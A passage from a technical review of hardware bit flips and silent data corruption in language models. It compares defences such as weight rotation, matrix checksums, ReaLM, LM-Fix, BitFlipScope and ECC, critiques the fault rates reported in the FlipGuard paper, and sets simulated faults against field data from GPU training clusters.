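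The SEC-DED results don't fit either. A 64-bit memory word holds two FP32 weights. If 1% of the weights contain one flipped bit each, the probability that exactly one of the two is hit is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98%, and the probability that both are hit is 0.01%. SEC-DED should therefore repair 99.5% of the affected words, assuming the check bits are intact. The remaining flips would affect 0.01% of the weights, a tenth of the lowest fault rate in the paper. GPT-2 scored 81.31% at that lowest rate without any defence, so it should score higher with SEC-DED at the 1% rate. The paper reports 76.52%, which is 0.91 points above the undefended score at 1%.

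The "1%" may refer to bits in this test, a rate at which SEC-DED would perform poorly. But GPT-2 would then have about 1.24 million flipped top exponent bits instead of 39,000, which would make its unprotected score even harder to explain. Memory ECC would also miss faults in activations or arithmetic, and the paper describes errors in the model's "numerical representations", which could include activations. But an unmasked activation can also reach 10^37, so activation faults don't explain the high unprotected scores either.

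One inconsistency exists regardless of number format. On MMLU, GPT-2 scored 29.10% with faults in 1% of its embedding parameters alone, but 32.71% with faults in 1% of the whole model. The second test should include as many embedding faults as the first, plus about 850,000 others, yet the model scored higher. The gap of 3.61 points is about twice the reported spread. The two tests must have differed in some way that the paper does not mention.

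The paper's parameter count points to the smallest GPT-2, although the paper labels the model GPT-2 Medium. The clean perplexity of 40.45 supports the parameter count, since *SANAI* measured a similar 42.9 for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on WikiText-2. If the model were GPT-2 Medium, which has about 355 million parameters, the expected number of top exponent bit flips would rise to about 111,000.

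A clean MMLU score of 45.17% is surprisingly high for either version. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of GPU faults during training, left GPT-2 Small out of its benchmark tests because the model is too limited to score meaningfully. In *SANAI*, Llama-3.2-1B, which has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, scored 31.6% on MMLU. Fine-tuning on exam questions might explain some of the difference, but Chen and colleagues do not say which questions they trained on.

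FlipGuard has no known independent replication, and the nearest comparisons suggest that bit flips do more damage than the paper reports. *SANAI* flipped 1% of the bits in an 8-bit integer version of GPT-2, which affects 7.7% of the weights. Without protection, perplexity rose to a million, the highest value the study records, even though a flip cannot push an integer weight far outside its normal range. In the AICrossSim test on Llama-3-70B, about one 16-bit number in 4,100 was wrong, a quarter of FlipGuard's lowest setting. Perplexity rose fourteenfold, even though the software had already zeroed the extreme values. FlipGuard's unprotected GPT-2 had forty times the Llama test's share of wrong numbers and no zeroing of extreme values, yet its perplexity only slightly more than doubled.

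The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a difference this large suggests that the FlipGuard experiments used milder faults than their description implies. The injection routine in the paper's public code repository should show which bits it flips, in what number format, and whether anything limits the result. Until someone checks the code and repeats the tests on newer models (the most recent ones here date from 2024), the ranking of FlipGuard's two halves is more trustworthy than the size of either gain. Even the ranking depends on how often the faults hit the top exponent bit.

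## Defences without retraining: rotation, checksums and repair

Several defences work on the finished model, so they suit operators who cannot spend days fine-tuning a large one or do not trust the gains reported for fine-tuning. Like range clipping and SAVE, they either limit the harm a bit flip can do or look for wrong values and correct them.

### Spreading out the outliers

A linear layer multiplies each weight by an activation x. If a flip changes the weight by Δ, the output changes by x × Δ, so the same flip does far more harm when x is an outlier. *Rotated Robustness* traces rare but catastrophic failures to flips in weights that are multiplied by these outliers. At a per-bit error rate of 3 × 10^−4 in the INT8 weights of OPT-125M, perplexity exceeded 100 in 26 of 500 runs but stayed close to normal in most.

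Flipping the sign bit of one weight in an INT8 version of Qwen2.5-7B raised perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000. The weight was in the input channel with the layer's largest activations, which reached 141. Exponent-bit protection could not have prevented this, because INT8 weights have no exponent bits.

The proposed defence rotates the activations before each linear layer and rotates the weights to match. If X holds the activations, W the weights, and Q is an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths, so that QQᵀ is the identity), then

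XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The result is the same, but each outlier now spreads over many channels. For two channels, a suitable Q is a Householder reflection, which mirrors every vector in a fixed line. It turns the pair (a, b) into

((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

For example, activations of 6 and 0.2 with weights of 0.05 and 0.1 give an output of 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32. After the rotation, the activations are about 4.38 and 4.10 and the weights about 0.106 and −0.035, so the output is still 0.465 − 0.145 = 0.32. If a bit flip adds 0.1 to one weight, the unrotated output changes by 0.6 for the first weight or 0.02 for the second. With the rotation, it changes by 0.44 or 0.41.

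The squares of the two possible errors add up to 0.36 in both cases because a rotation preserves lengths. For a weight error of a given size, rotation therefore doesn't reduce the average squared error, but it replaces a small chance of a huge error with many modest ones, which models tolerate much better. The effect grows with the number of channels. An outlier of 6 spread over 4,096 channels contributes only about 0.09 to each.

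Mixing every channel with every other takes time, so the method first runs the model on 128 text samples and ranks the channels by their largest activation. It mixes the most extreme channels with all the others and the rest with fewer. Before deployment, it rotates the weights once to match and converts them to INT8 again, which slightly changes the rounding. During inference, it rotates only the activations.

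The table shows results from 1,000 runs per model at a per-bit error rate of 3 × 10^−4, which flips at least one bit in about 0.24% of the weights. A run counted as a failure if its perplexity exceeded 100. The generic rotation follows QuaRot, a method for compressing models to fewer bits.

| Model | Failed runs, no defence | Worst perplexity, no defence | Worst, generic rotation | Worst, Rotated Robustness |
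|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.2% | 226 | 15.49 | 15.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1% | 153 | 12.21 | 12.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1% | 934 | 6.35 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 32,500 | 8.39 | 8.43 |

No run failed with either rotation. Three of the unprotected models failed only once or twice in 1,000 runs, so for them the worst perplexities are better evidence than the failure counts. The generic rotation worked just as well against random flips, so anyone who already uses one for compression probably has this protection.

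The specialised rotation slows inference less than the generic one. On an NVIDIA H200 GPU processing eight sequences at once, it slowed prefill by 5.2–14.1% and decode by 0.5–9.8%, compared with 13.9–68.2% and 4.1–15.1% for the generic rotation. It needed 0.1–0.6% more storage.

The same tests included RADAR, an earlier defence that checks groups of 512 weights and suppresses any group that looks corrupt. At this error rate, about 71% of the groups contain at least one flip, and RADAR failed in every run. Suppressing a group erases its healthy weights along with the damaged one, so this repair only makes sense when flips are rare.

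Rotation would not be enough for floating-point weights, because a weight of 10^37 ruins the output whatever activation it multiplies. Rotation also does not cover the embedding table, the scale factors or the normalization parameters. The normalization parameters multiply each channel by its own factor, so rotating the channels first would change the result.

### Checking the sums of a matrix product

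Checksums can detect errors in the multiplication itself. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by W gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which must equal the column sums of the product. The row sums of W are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93, the row sums of the product. If a flip turns the 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72 and the second row to 101 instead of 93. The error must be where that column and row cross, and subtracting 8 repairs it.

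This check can miss a flipped weight. If the 8 in W becomes 0 before the multiplication, the product has the rows (19, 6) and (43, 18). The column check uses the corrupted W, so the predicted and actual sums of the second column are both 24. The row check detects the fault only if the row sums of W were computed before the flip. In that case, the predicted row sums of the product are 41 and 93, but the actual sums are 25 and 61.

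Stored row sums also have a speed advantage. For T tokens and a layer with k inputs and n outputs, the product takes T × k × n multiplications. The column check adds k × n, which is 0.05% of that for a prompt of 2,000 tokens but 100% when the model generates one token at a time. With stored sums, the row check adds T × k, which is 1/n of the product's multiplications for any number of tokens. However, floating-point rounding makes the sums differ slightly even without faults, so the check needs a tolerance and misses smaller errors.

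### ReaLM: ignoring harmless errors

The classic checksum method repeats the calculation after every mismatch. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, propose repeating it only when the errors are likely to affect the model's output. Their aim is to run AI chips below the normal voltage, which saves energy but causes arithmetic errors because some signals arrive too late. A small added circuit does the following:

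1. It compares the predicted and actual column sums and adds up the differences to a total D.
2. It sets a threshold θ with log₂ θ = b − (a − 1) × log₂ D, where a is greater than 1.
3. It counts the differences larger than θ.
4. If the count exceeds a limit, the chip repeats the calculation at normal voltage.

The threshold falls as the total error grows. With the made-up values a = 1.5 and b = 30, a total of 2^20 gives a threshold of 2^20, and a total of 2^30 lowers it to 2^15. The real values of a and b come from fault-injection tests that allow perplexity to rise by at most 0.3 or accuracy to fall by at most 0.5%.

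The rule reflects how differently layers react to errors. Most tolerate a few huge errors or many tiny ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones. The attention output layer and the MLP's final layer, however, fail after a few large errors. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the normalization that follows them. Their explanation fits better than that of Huang and colleagues, who blamed compression for the fragility of the MLP's final layer, because the attention output layer is also fragile but doesn't compress anything.

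At 0.72 volts instead of the normal 0.9, errors in the layer that computes the keys raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. ReaLM's circuit added about 1.4% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power consumption.

ReaLM's largest energy saving, 35.83% compared with earlier protection methods, applies only to the layer that computes the attention values in OPT-1.3B. In Llama-3-8B, the saving was 2.40% for the attention output layer and 3.12% for the MLP's final layer. Savings average about 11% over all of Llama-3-8B's linear layers, assuming that energy use is proportional to the number of multiplications and that each type of layer runs at its own best voltage. All these figures come from simulated chip designs.

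### Four remedies for ordinary GPUs

Huang and colleagues propose four changes that need no new hardware. One is to apply checksums only where errors do the most harm, in layers whose output vector is no longer than their input vector, such as the attention output and the MLP's final layer. This recovered between 80.04% and 90.31% of the accuracy lost to faults, depending on the model and task, while covering less than a third of the multiplication work. That fraction is based on arithmetic operations, and the time saved could be smaller because checksums also require extra memory accesses.

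Another proposal is to generate the first token twice. After reading the prompt, the model has its key-value cache, so it can process the last prompt token again and compare the two results. If they differ, it discards the work and starts over. This detected 82.20% of the faults that lowered accuracy and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. It mostly missed faults that had corrupted the cache, since both attempts then start from the same wrong context. It would also miss many flipped weights, because they affect both attempts. The comparison is simplest when the model always picks the most likely token, because random sampling could produce two different tokens without a fault.

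Mixed precision uses INT8 for the MLP's final layer and FP16 for everything else. On ARC, with a computation fault at the first token, this raised Phi's accuracy from 81.76% to 83.01%. Without faults, it lowered accuracy from 85.20% to 84.39%. The change therefore helps overall only if more than 39% of runs contain such a fault, or more than 31% on BoolQ. This makes it not worthwhile on normal hardware, although a model that already uses INT8 gets the benefit with no further loss of accuracy.

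The last remedy is to put more worked examples in the prompt. With the same kind of fault, Phi's accuracy on ARC rose from 78.46% with no examples to 81.76% with ten, while its accuracy without faults stayed fairly stable. Adding examples needs no access to the weights, so customers of an online service could do it. But longer prompts take more computing time, and too many examples can lower accuracy.

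*RetryTrigger* (2026) repeats whole inferences that look suspicious. Like repeating a single step after a range alarm, this helps against brief arithmetic faults but not against flipped weights.

### Testing the model with a fixed prompt

*LM-Fix* checks a model's weights by running the model on a fixed test prompt. Before deployment, the operator runs the prompt and stores the output of the last layer before a token is chosen. The system later reruns the prompt and checks that the output matches the stored one exactly. A bit flip in a weight usually changes the output, because almost every weight is used in the calculation. The test can run after each answer, before the user sees it, or every few minutes.

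The table gives the share of single bit flips detected in 500,000 injections per model, and the time added by running the test after every answer of up to 200 tokens.

| Model | Detected, 200-token test | Extra time | Detected, 1,000-token test | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 mini, INT8 | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 96.6% | 7.7% | 98.9% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 93.6% | 4.0% | 98.1% | 17.0% |
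| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 91.1% | 1.0% | 97.7% | 3.5% |

In most cases, detection rates near 99% therefore require a longer test than the one that adds 1% to 7.7% overhead. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits, where rounding hides the change, and they had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

The test could also miss other harmful flips. It reads only the embedding rows for its own tokens, so it cannot detect a flip in any other row unless the model also uses the table as its output head. In Llama 3.1 8B, the embedding table is separate from the output head and holds about 6.5% of the parameters. If the injected flips had been spread evenly over the whole model, a 1,000-token test could not have reached a detection rate of 98.1%, so the injections presumably left this table out. In a mixture-of-experts model, the test would also miss flips in experts that it does not use.

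The LM-Fix paper lists arithmetic faults among those the method can handle, but the method's test cannot detect a brief fault that corrupts an answer and disappears before the test begins. The exact comparison also requires identical rounding every time, so a change in software or in how the GPU groups requests could cause a false alarm.

After a mismatch, LM-Fix clears the cache and repeats the test. If the mismatch remains, it compares the output of each layer with a stored reference to find the damaged layer. It then finds the affected columns of the weight matrix, rotates the matrix by 90 degrees and repeats the search to find the affected rows. The damaged weights lie where these rows and columns cross. Because the correct output and the healthy weights are known, LM-Fix can solve for the original values of the damaged weights. It treats the stored bits as integers to avoid rounding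 errors, so the recovered values are exact.

The reference data for repairs takes 1.9–5% of the model's memory and can repair up to 50 damaged weights per layer. This is more than enough for occasional flips but far too little for FlipGuard's 1% setting, where a layer with 16.8 million weights would contain about 168,000 damaged ones. The repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model from a disk or a remote server. The comparison does not include reloading from a copy in the main processor's memory, which a server could use to restore a 16 GB model in about a quarter of a second.

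### Finding the damaged block

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) locates a fault after a model has started to give bad answers. If a clean copy exists, the method runs both models on the same inputs and compares their internal vectors after each block. The similarity drops suddenly at the damaged block. It then compares the attention and MLP layers inside that block, and finally the individual weights. Replacing the damaged weights with those from the clean copy restored full accuracy in every test.

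This reduces weight comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million in an example with 16 blocks. However, that count excludes running the clean model, which requires reading all its weights anyway. An operator could instead store a short fingerprint of each weight matrix in advance and look for the matrix that no longer matches its fingerprint.

BitFlipScope is more useful when no clean copy exists. It multiplies each block's contribution by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and measures how the loss changes on questions with known answers. Amplifying a damaged block raises the loss sharply, while weakening it lowers the loss. The method adds up the sizes of these changes for each block and flags blocks whose totals are far above the median. With two factors and 32 blocks, this takes 64 passes over the question set. As few as 64 questions were enough to rank the damaged block first.

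The system then removes the damaged block's contribution. In Llama 3.2 3B, one flip had reduced MMLU accuracy from 61% to 3.2%, and removing the block raised it to 51%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%. A loss of 10 to 13 points may be acceptable until the operator can reload the weights.

Karamat and colleagues' test on a healthy model produced no false alarms, but they chose flips for their large effect and tested only four blocks in each model. Most random flips change the loss much less, so the damaged block might not stand out.

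### Requirements, gaps and combinations with the exponent mask

| Defence | What it needs | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Access to the weights, sample text and an extra step before each linear layer | Faults outside linear-layer weights, and huge values from exponent flips |
| ReaLM | A chip with the added circuit, and memory with ECC | Flipped weights, and many calculations when serving one user at a time |
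| Selective checksums | Modified multiplication routines | Faults in unchecked layers, and flipped weights unless the sums are older than the flip |
| First token twice | Time for one more token | Faults in later tokens, in the cache and in many weights |
| Mixed precision | Access to the weights | Faults in all other layers |
| More examples | A longer prompt | Any fault strong enough to outweigh the examples |
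| LM-Fix | Spare time, and reference data from the clean model | Brief faults, and weights that the test does not use |
| BitFlipScope | A clean copy, or questions with known answers | Brief faults, and flips with little effect on the loss |

None of these studies combines its defence with exponent-bit protection, although the tests by Huang and colleagues singled out the top exponent bit.

LM-Fix and the exponent mask would work well together. Applying the mask on every read would prevent the most destructive weight errors between tests, and the tests would find most of the harmful flips in the remaining bits. The operator would only have to clip the weights before recording the reference outputs.

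Rotation might make the clipping unnecessary. If the weight of 126.5 in Llama-3-70B is in a layer with 8,192 inputs, a rotation that mixes all of them would spread it into contributions of about 1.4 each. The rotated weights could then all stay below 2, and the mask would work without changing what the layer computes. The contributions from several large weights that feed the same output could still add up to more than 2, so the operator would have to check each layer after rotating it.

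## Simulated faults and faults on real machines

Most tests of these defences use software to inject random bit flips into a working computer. Real hardware usually produces far fewer flips, and many of its faults do not involve stored weights.

### How many flips to expect

Wen and colleagues list typical per-bit error rates for four kinds of hardware. The table shows these rates applied to a model with 8 billion BF16 parameters (1.28 × 10^11 bits), and also includes FlipGuard's main test setting.

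| Hardware | Per-bit error rate | Expected flips | Flips in top exponent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre memory with ECC | 10^−12 to 10^−11 | 0.13 to 1.3 | 0.008 to 0.08 |
| On-chip SRAM, normal voltage | 10^−10 to 10^−8 | 13 to 1,280 | 0.8 to 80 |
| On-chip SRAM, reduced voltage | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 1,280 to 12,800 | 80 to 800 |
| Systems exposed to radiation | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 128,000 to 1.28 million | 8,000 to 80,000 |
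| FlipGuard, 1% of parameters hit | 6.25 × 10^−4 (3.1 × 10^−4 in FP32) | 80 million | 5 million |

FlipGuard's 1% setting, even by its lower FP32 figure, is about 30 times the highest rate for radiation and at least 30 million times the rates for protected memory. Its lowest setting, 0.1%, is still three times the highest rate for radiation.

Wen and colleagues give hardware error rates without a time unit, although flips accumulate over time. Their range for protected memory comes from a 2009 field study of DRAM errors. Field studies count errors over months of operation, so the original rate was almost certainly per hour or some other period. Their range for reduced voltage comes from a 2017 study of SRAM cells that fail at very low voltage, where the natural measure, the share of cells that fail, needs no time unit. For radiation, they cite a 2021 study of soft errors in GPU memory, where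 the number of wrong bits depends on the length of exposure. They give no source for SRAM at normal voltage. In their own experiments, the rate is the probability that a stored bit is wrong.

The missing unit makes a large difference. If 10^−12 is a rate per hour, the 8-billion-parameter model would have about three flips a day and 92 in a 30-day month. It is also unclear whether the rate includes flips that ECC corrects.

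If the rate of 92 flips a month was measured before correction, ECC should remove practically all of them. The model fills 2 billion 64-bit memory words. If the flips land on these words independently, two will hit the same word about once in 40,000 years, even if the operator reloads the model only once a month and ECC repairs nothing in between. SEC-DED is therefore most effective against single independent flips, the kind most studies inject. The errors that get past it must have other causes.

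Few chips have 16 GB of on-chip memory, so most pass the weights through a small buffer. For SRAM, the table therefore shows roughly how many wrong bits the processor would receive each time it reads the whole model. Low-voltage chips can also have much higher error rates than the table shows. One chip on which Stutz and colleagues tested their networks had 1.08% of its bits wrong, about 35 times FlipGuard's per-bit rate at the 1% setting. Low voltage is thus the only case in which FlipGuard's fault rates are not too high. But FlipGuard picks its flips at random, so it doesn't reproduce the fixed set of faulty cells on such a chip.

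### Faults that hit many bits

The bits of one word usually come from several memory chips. If each chip contributes eight bits, a broken chip can corrupt up to eight bits in every word. A broken row damages many neighbouring words at once. SEC-DED cannot correct such faults and may not detect them.

The exponent mask limits the damage from a broken row fairly well. Suppose a row of 1,024 bytes, holding 512 neighbouring BF16 weights, returns random bits. In about half of the weights the top exponent bit will be 1, so their absolute values will range from 2 to around 10^38, or they will be infinite or NaN. The mask keeps the absolute values of all 512 below 2. The other seven exponent bits are still random, so only about 16 of the weights have absolute values of 1/8 or more, and nearly all the rest become tiny. Replacing 512 weights with tiny values and about 16 wrong ones of noticeable size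 does far less damage than a single weight of 10^37 can do.

Some studies imitate uncorrectable memory errors by flipping two bits in one weight. Rubey and colleagues chose this fault because single-error correction cannot repair it. However, SEC-DED still detects two flips in a word, so on a machine where it is working, the fault would typically cause a crash rather than leave an agent running with a corrupted weight. The two-bit tests are more relevant to memory without this detection.

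A model that withstands random bit flips may still fail when an adversary chooses the flips, because the adversary can search for the rare ones that do the most harm.

### What neutron beams reveal

A neutron beam exposes a chip to far more particles than it would meet on the ground, which makes rare radiation faults common enough to study. *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) cites beam experiments that Roquet and colleagues published in 2024 on vision transformers, which are transformers that process images. Switching on the GPU's ECC reduced silent data corruption but did not eliminate it, and could increase the number of errors that the GPU detected but could not correct.

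Some of the remaining errors came from the GPU's shared memory, a small on-chip store, and from its warp scheduler, the circuit that decides which group of calculations runs next. A code that protects stored data cannot correct scheduler faults. Faults in these two components produced huge values, infinities and NaNs, which led to wrong classifications.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues' own results come from simulations that flipped random bits in the weights and check bits of two small vision transformers with 5.7 million parameters. SEC-DED kept accuracy high up to a per-bit error rate of 10^−5. At that rate, the FP32 version should contain on average only about 0.7 words of 64 data bits with two flips. At 10^−4 it should contain about 73, so it is not surprising that SEC-DED eventually fails.

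They also tested a defence called MSET, which overwrites the two lowest mantissa bits of each weight with copies of the top exponent bit. Before using the weight, the software takes a majority vote among these three bits. This needs no extra memory, and unlike FlipGuard's mask it also works for weights of 2 or more. The models still worked at a bit-flip rate of 3 × 10^−5 with MSET alone, and at 10^−4, or about 18,000 flips, with MSET and ECC together.

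In these simulations, protection fails only once enough bits in memory have flipped. In the beam experiments, some failures started outside main memory, and neither MSET nor the exponent mask would prevent a scheduler fault.

### Defective GPUs in training clusters

Large training runs provide the best evidence of how often GPUs silently miscalculate. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a detection system that ran in ByteDance's clusters for 35 million GPU-hours. AEGIS checks the checksums of matrix products and compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice. If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

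AEGIS found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the training loss. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

This is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, and a single server with eight GPUs about every 28 years. Meta reported a similar rate for its training of Llama 3, with six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. But Meta counted interruptions, and most of the ByteDance incidents caused no interruption. If we count only visible failures at ByteDance, the rate falls to one per 12 million GPU-hours.

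All 18 incidents came from lasting defects that caused repeated errors on the same GPUs, at intervals ranging from seconds to days. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, then failed again a month later. Of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined in detail, seven miscalculated matrix products, attention or normalization, and one had a memory fault. On that machine, a stored number came back with a single flipped bit, and ECC did not react. ECC should correct such errors, so Lei and colleagues suspect that ECC itself had failed.

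The arithmetic errors followed patterns, unlike independent random flips. On one GPU, the wrong values formed a regular pattern in the output matrix, mostly in groups of four neighbouring numbers. Lei and colleagues traced them to the matrix unit in one small part of the chip, where the ordinary arithmetic units gave correct results for the same inputs. In another test, a multiplication that should have produced −8.58 × 10^20 sometimes returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The multiplication failed only when its inputs lay within certain ranges.

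AEGIS may have missed some memory faults. If a weight flips before both of the calculations that the system compares, both use the same wrong weight and their results match. The low number of detected memory faults therefore doesn't prove that weights almost never flip, although a low number is expected if ECC corrects most such flips.

### Errors that depend on age and workload

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. A quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, another quarter within the first two months, 10% within six months and 40% around one year after deployment. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. A fault rate measured on new hardware may therefore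 underestimate the rate a year later.

The error rates also varied between GPUs. When the researchers repeated the calculations that had exposed a defect, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Neither a GPU's count of ECC errors nor its temperature or clock frequency predicted whether it would miscalculate.

Number formats that limit the damage from flipped bits in weights do not necessarily protect against faulty arithmetic. Four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication all multiplied BF16 and FP16 numbers correctly, but two of them made errors with INT8. Four devices are too few to rank the formats, but they show that a defective arithmetic unit can produce errors in an integer model even when its weights are intact.

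Some errors were also too small for range clipping to detect, such as those from one GPU, which were below 10^−3. Another GPU produced errors in the thousands, and clipping could catch many of its errors.

Because the errors depend on the inputs, short tests often fail to find them. In Lei and colleagues' study of eight faulty machines, the manufacturer's tests detected only two. The machines in the study had already passed earlier tests, so they were harder to catch than average. LM-Fix's fixed test prompt can reliably detect many flipped weights, but it may miss arithmetic faults if it never produces the input values that trigger them.

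### What defective machines do to a model

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. Each ran alongside a healthy machine that performed the same calculations, so any difference came from the hardware. In a first test, three machines made no errors, while almost 3% of the numbers in the worst machine's attention outputs were wrong. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

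The gradient error in a single training step was small, never exceeding 5.1% of the gradient's size even on the worst machine. But over many steps, the parameters drifted away from those on the healthy machine, while the training loss stayed almost the same.

Hardware faults during fine-tuning can change a model's parameters without making it perform worse. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions, and most models from faulty machines scored about as well as the one from healthy hardware. On CosmosQA, a reading test, all but one of the models from faulty machines gave different answers from the healthy model on at most 6.2% of the questions, compared with 6.7% for a model trained on healthy hardware with the data in a different order.

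The exception was a machine on which the loss jumped near the end of training. The finished model answered none of the CosmosQA test questions correctly, while the model trained on the healthy machine answered 90.79% correctly. The loss also jumped on two other machines, but earlier, and both models recovered to about 90%, so the harm depended on the timing of the jump as well as on the defect. In a large cluster, one faulty machine contributes only part of each gradient, so the small errors should matter less than in these tests, where the faulty machine computed the whole gradient.

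In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained models on 12 machines with defective hardware. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. With a low rate, the final loss on the worst machine was only 0.17% higher than on healthy hardware. With a rate ten times as high, training on one machine broke down completely, and five machines did clearly worse than the healthy one. Training a model with wider layers ended in NaNs on a machine that had made no errors with the standard model. The wider model seems to have either used the defective circuit more or produced values that the defect could more easily turn into NaN.

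Pei and colleagues also tried limiting each number in the gradient, much as range clipping limits activations. A tight fixed limit prevented the breakdown but considerably raised the loss on healthy hardware. Limits that adapted to each parameter's usual gradient gave a better trade-off. None of the limits prevented the NaNs.

Experiments on defective machines cannot show which bits matter most, because the researchers do not control the errors. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) therefore injected flips directly into a GPU's matrix-multiplication instructions while training Llama-style models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters in BF16. In their first experiment, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect, and flips in the top three exponent bits produced NaNs. Faults did much more harm while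 the GPU was computing gradients than while it was computing the model's predictions.

The study also found a weakness in gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks an overly large gradient by multiplying it by the permitted size divided by its actual size. If a fault makes the actual size infinite, this factor is zero and the whole gradient becomes zero. The model then moves only in the direction of its earlier updates, and a large cluster loses the work thousands of GPUs did in that step.

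The damage depended strongly on the fault rate. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults, 4.30 with faults in one step out of a thousand, 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten and 7.38 with faults in every step. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their fault rates as stress tests, well above those in real clusters. Repeating any step with a suspicious jump in the size of the parameter update brought the loss back to normal, and detecting these jumps slowed training by about 1%. On a defective GPU, however, the fault might return during the repeated step, which never happened in these tests.

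The flips in this study affected selected bits and left the rest of the number correct. A defective arithmetic unit can corrupt many bits at once, so these results do not show that real faults outside the exponent are harmless.

### Which machines need which defence

For a model that runs on data-centre GPUs with working ECC, exponent-bit protection and fine-tuning on flipped weights address an unlikely problem. Defective arithmetic is a greater concern, and it requires the operator to check calculations and remove faulty GPUs. Ma and colleagues' checksums regularly flagged errors on only one of the 15 machines. AEGIS, which adds up its checksums at higher precision, did better, but comparing repeated calculations still found most of its incidents. These studies all concern training. A company that only runs finished models uses the same arithmetic units but usually doesn't calculate anything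 twice, so making this comparison would require extra computation.

Consumer cards and older cards without ECC do not protect the weights from bit flips. If their memory flips 10^−12 of its bits per hour, the 8-billion-parameter model would have a flip in a top exponent bit about once every five days. The exponent mask would prevent most of the resulting failures. Reloading the model every night would too, and it would also repair all the other bits. The mask is more useful if a memory cell is permanently faulty, because reloading cannot repair the cell.

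The case for fault-aware training is much stronger on low-voltage accelerators. Their faults are always present, so better accuracy under faults is worth a small loss of clean accuracy, and the lower voltage saves energy. At the rates in the table, an unprotected BF16 model would have 80 to 800 flipped top exponent bits, enough to ruin it. Such a chip therefore needs integer weights or the mask before training on the remaining flips can help. ReaLM's checks suit the arithmetic errors that low voltage also causes.

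Computers in orbit face more radiation, and Altenbernd and colleagues note that proposals for data centres in space could make this a practical problem for language models. Of the fine-tuning tests, AICrossSim's on Llama-3-70B came closest to the radiation range, with a per-bit error rate just above it, and fine-tuning removed most of the rise in perplexity. Fine-tuning could be worthwhile at such rates if ECC and regular reloading cannot keep the number of flips lower. It would not prevent the errors that neutron beams caused in shared memory and the warp scheduler, so a system in orbit would also have to check its calculations.
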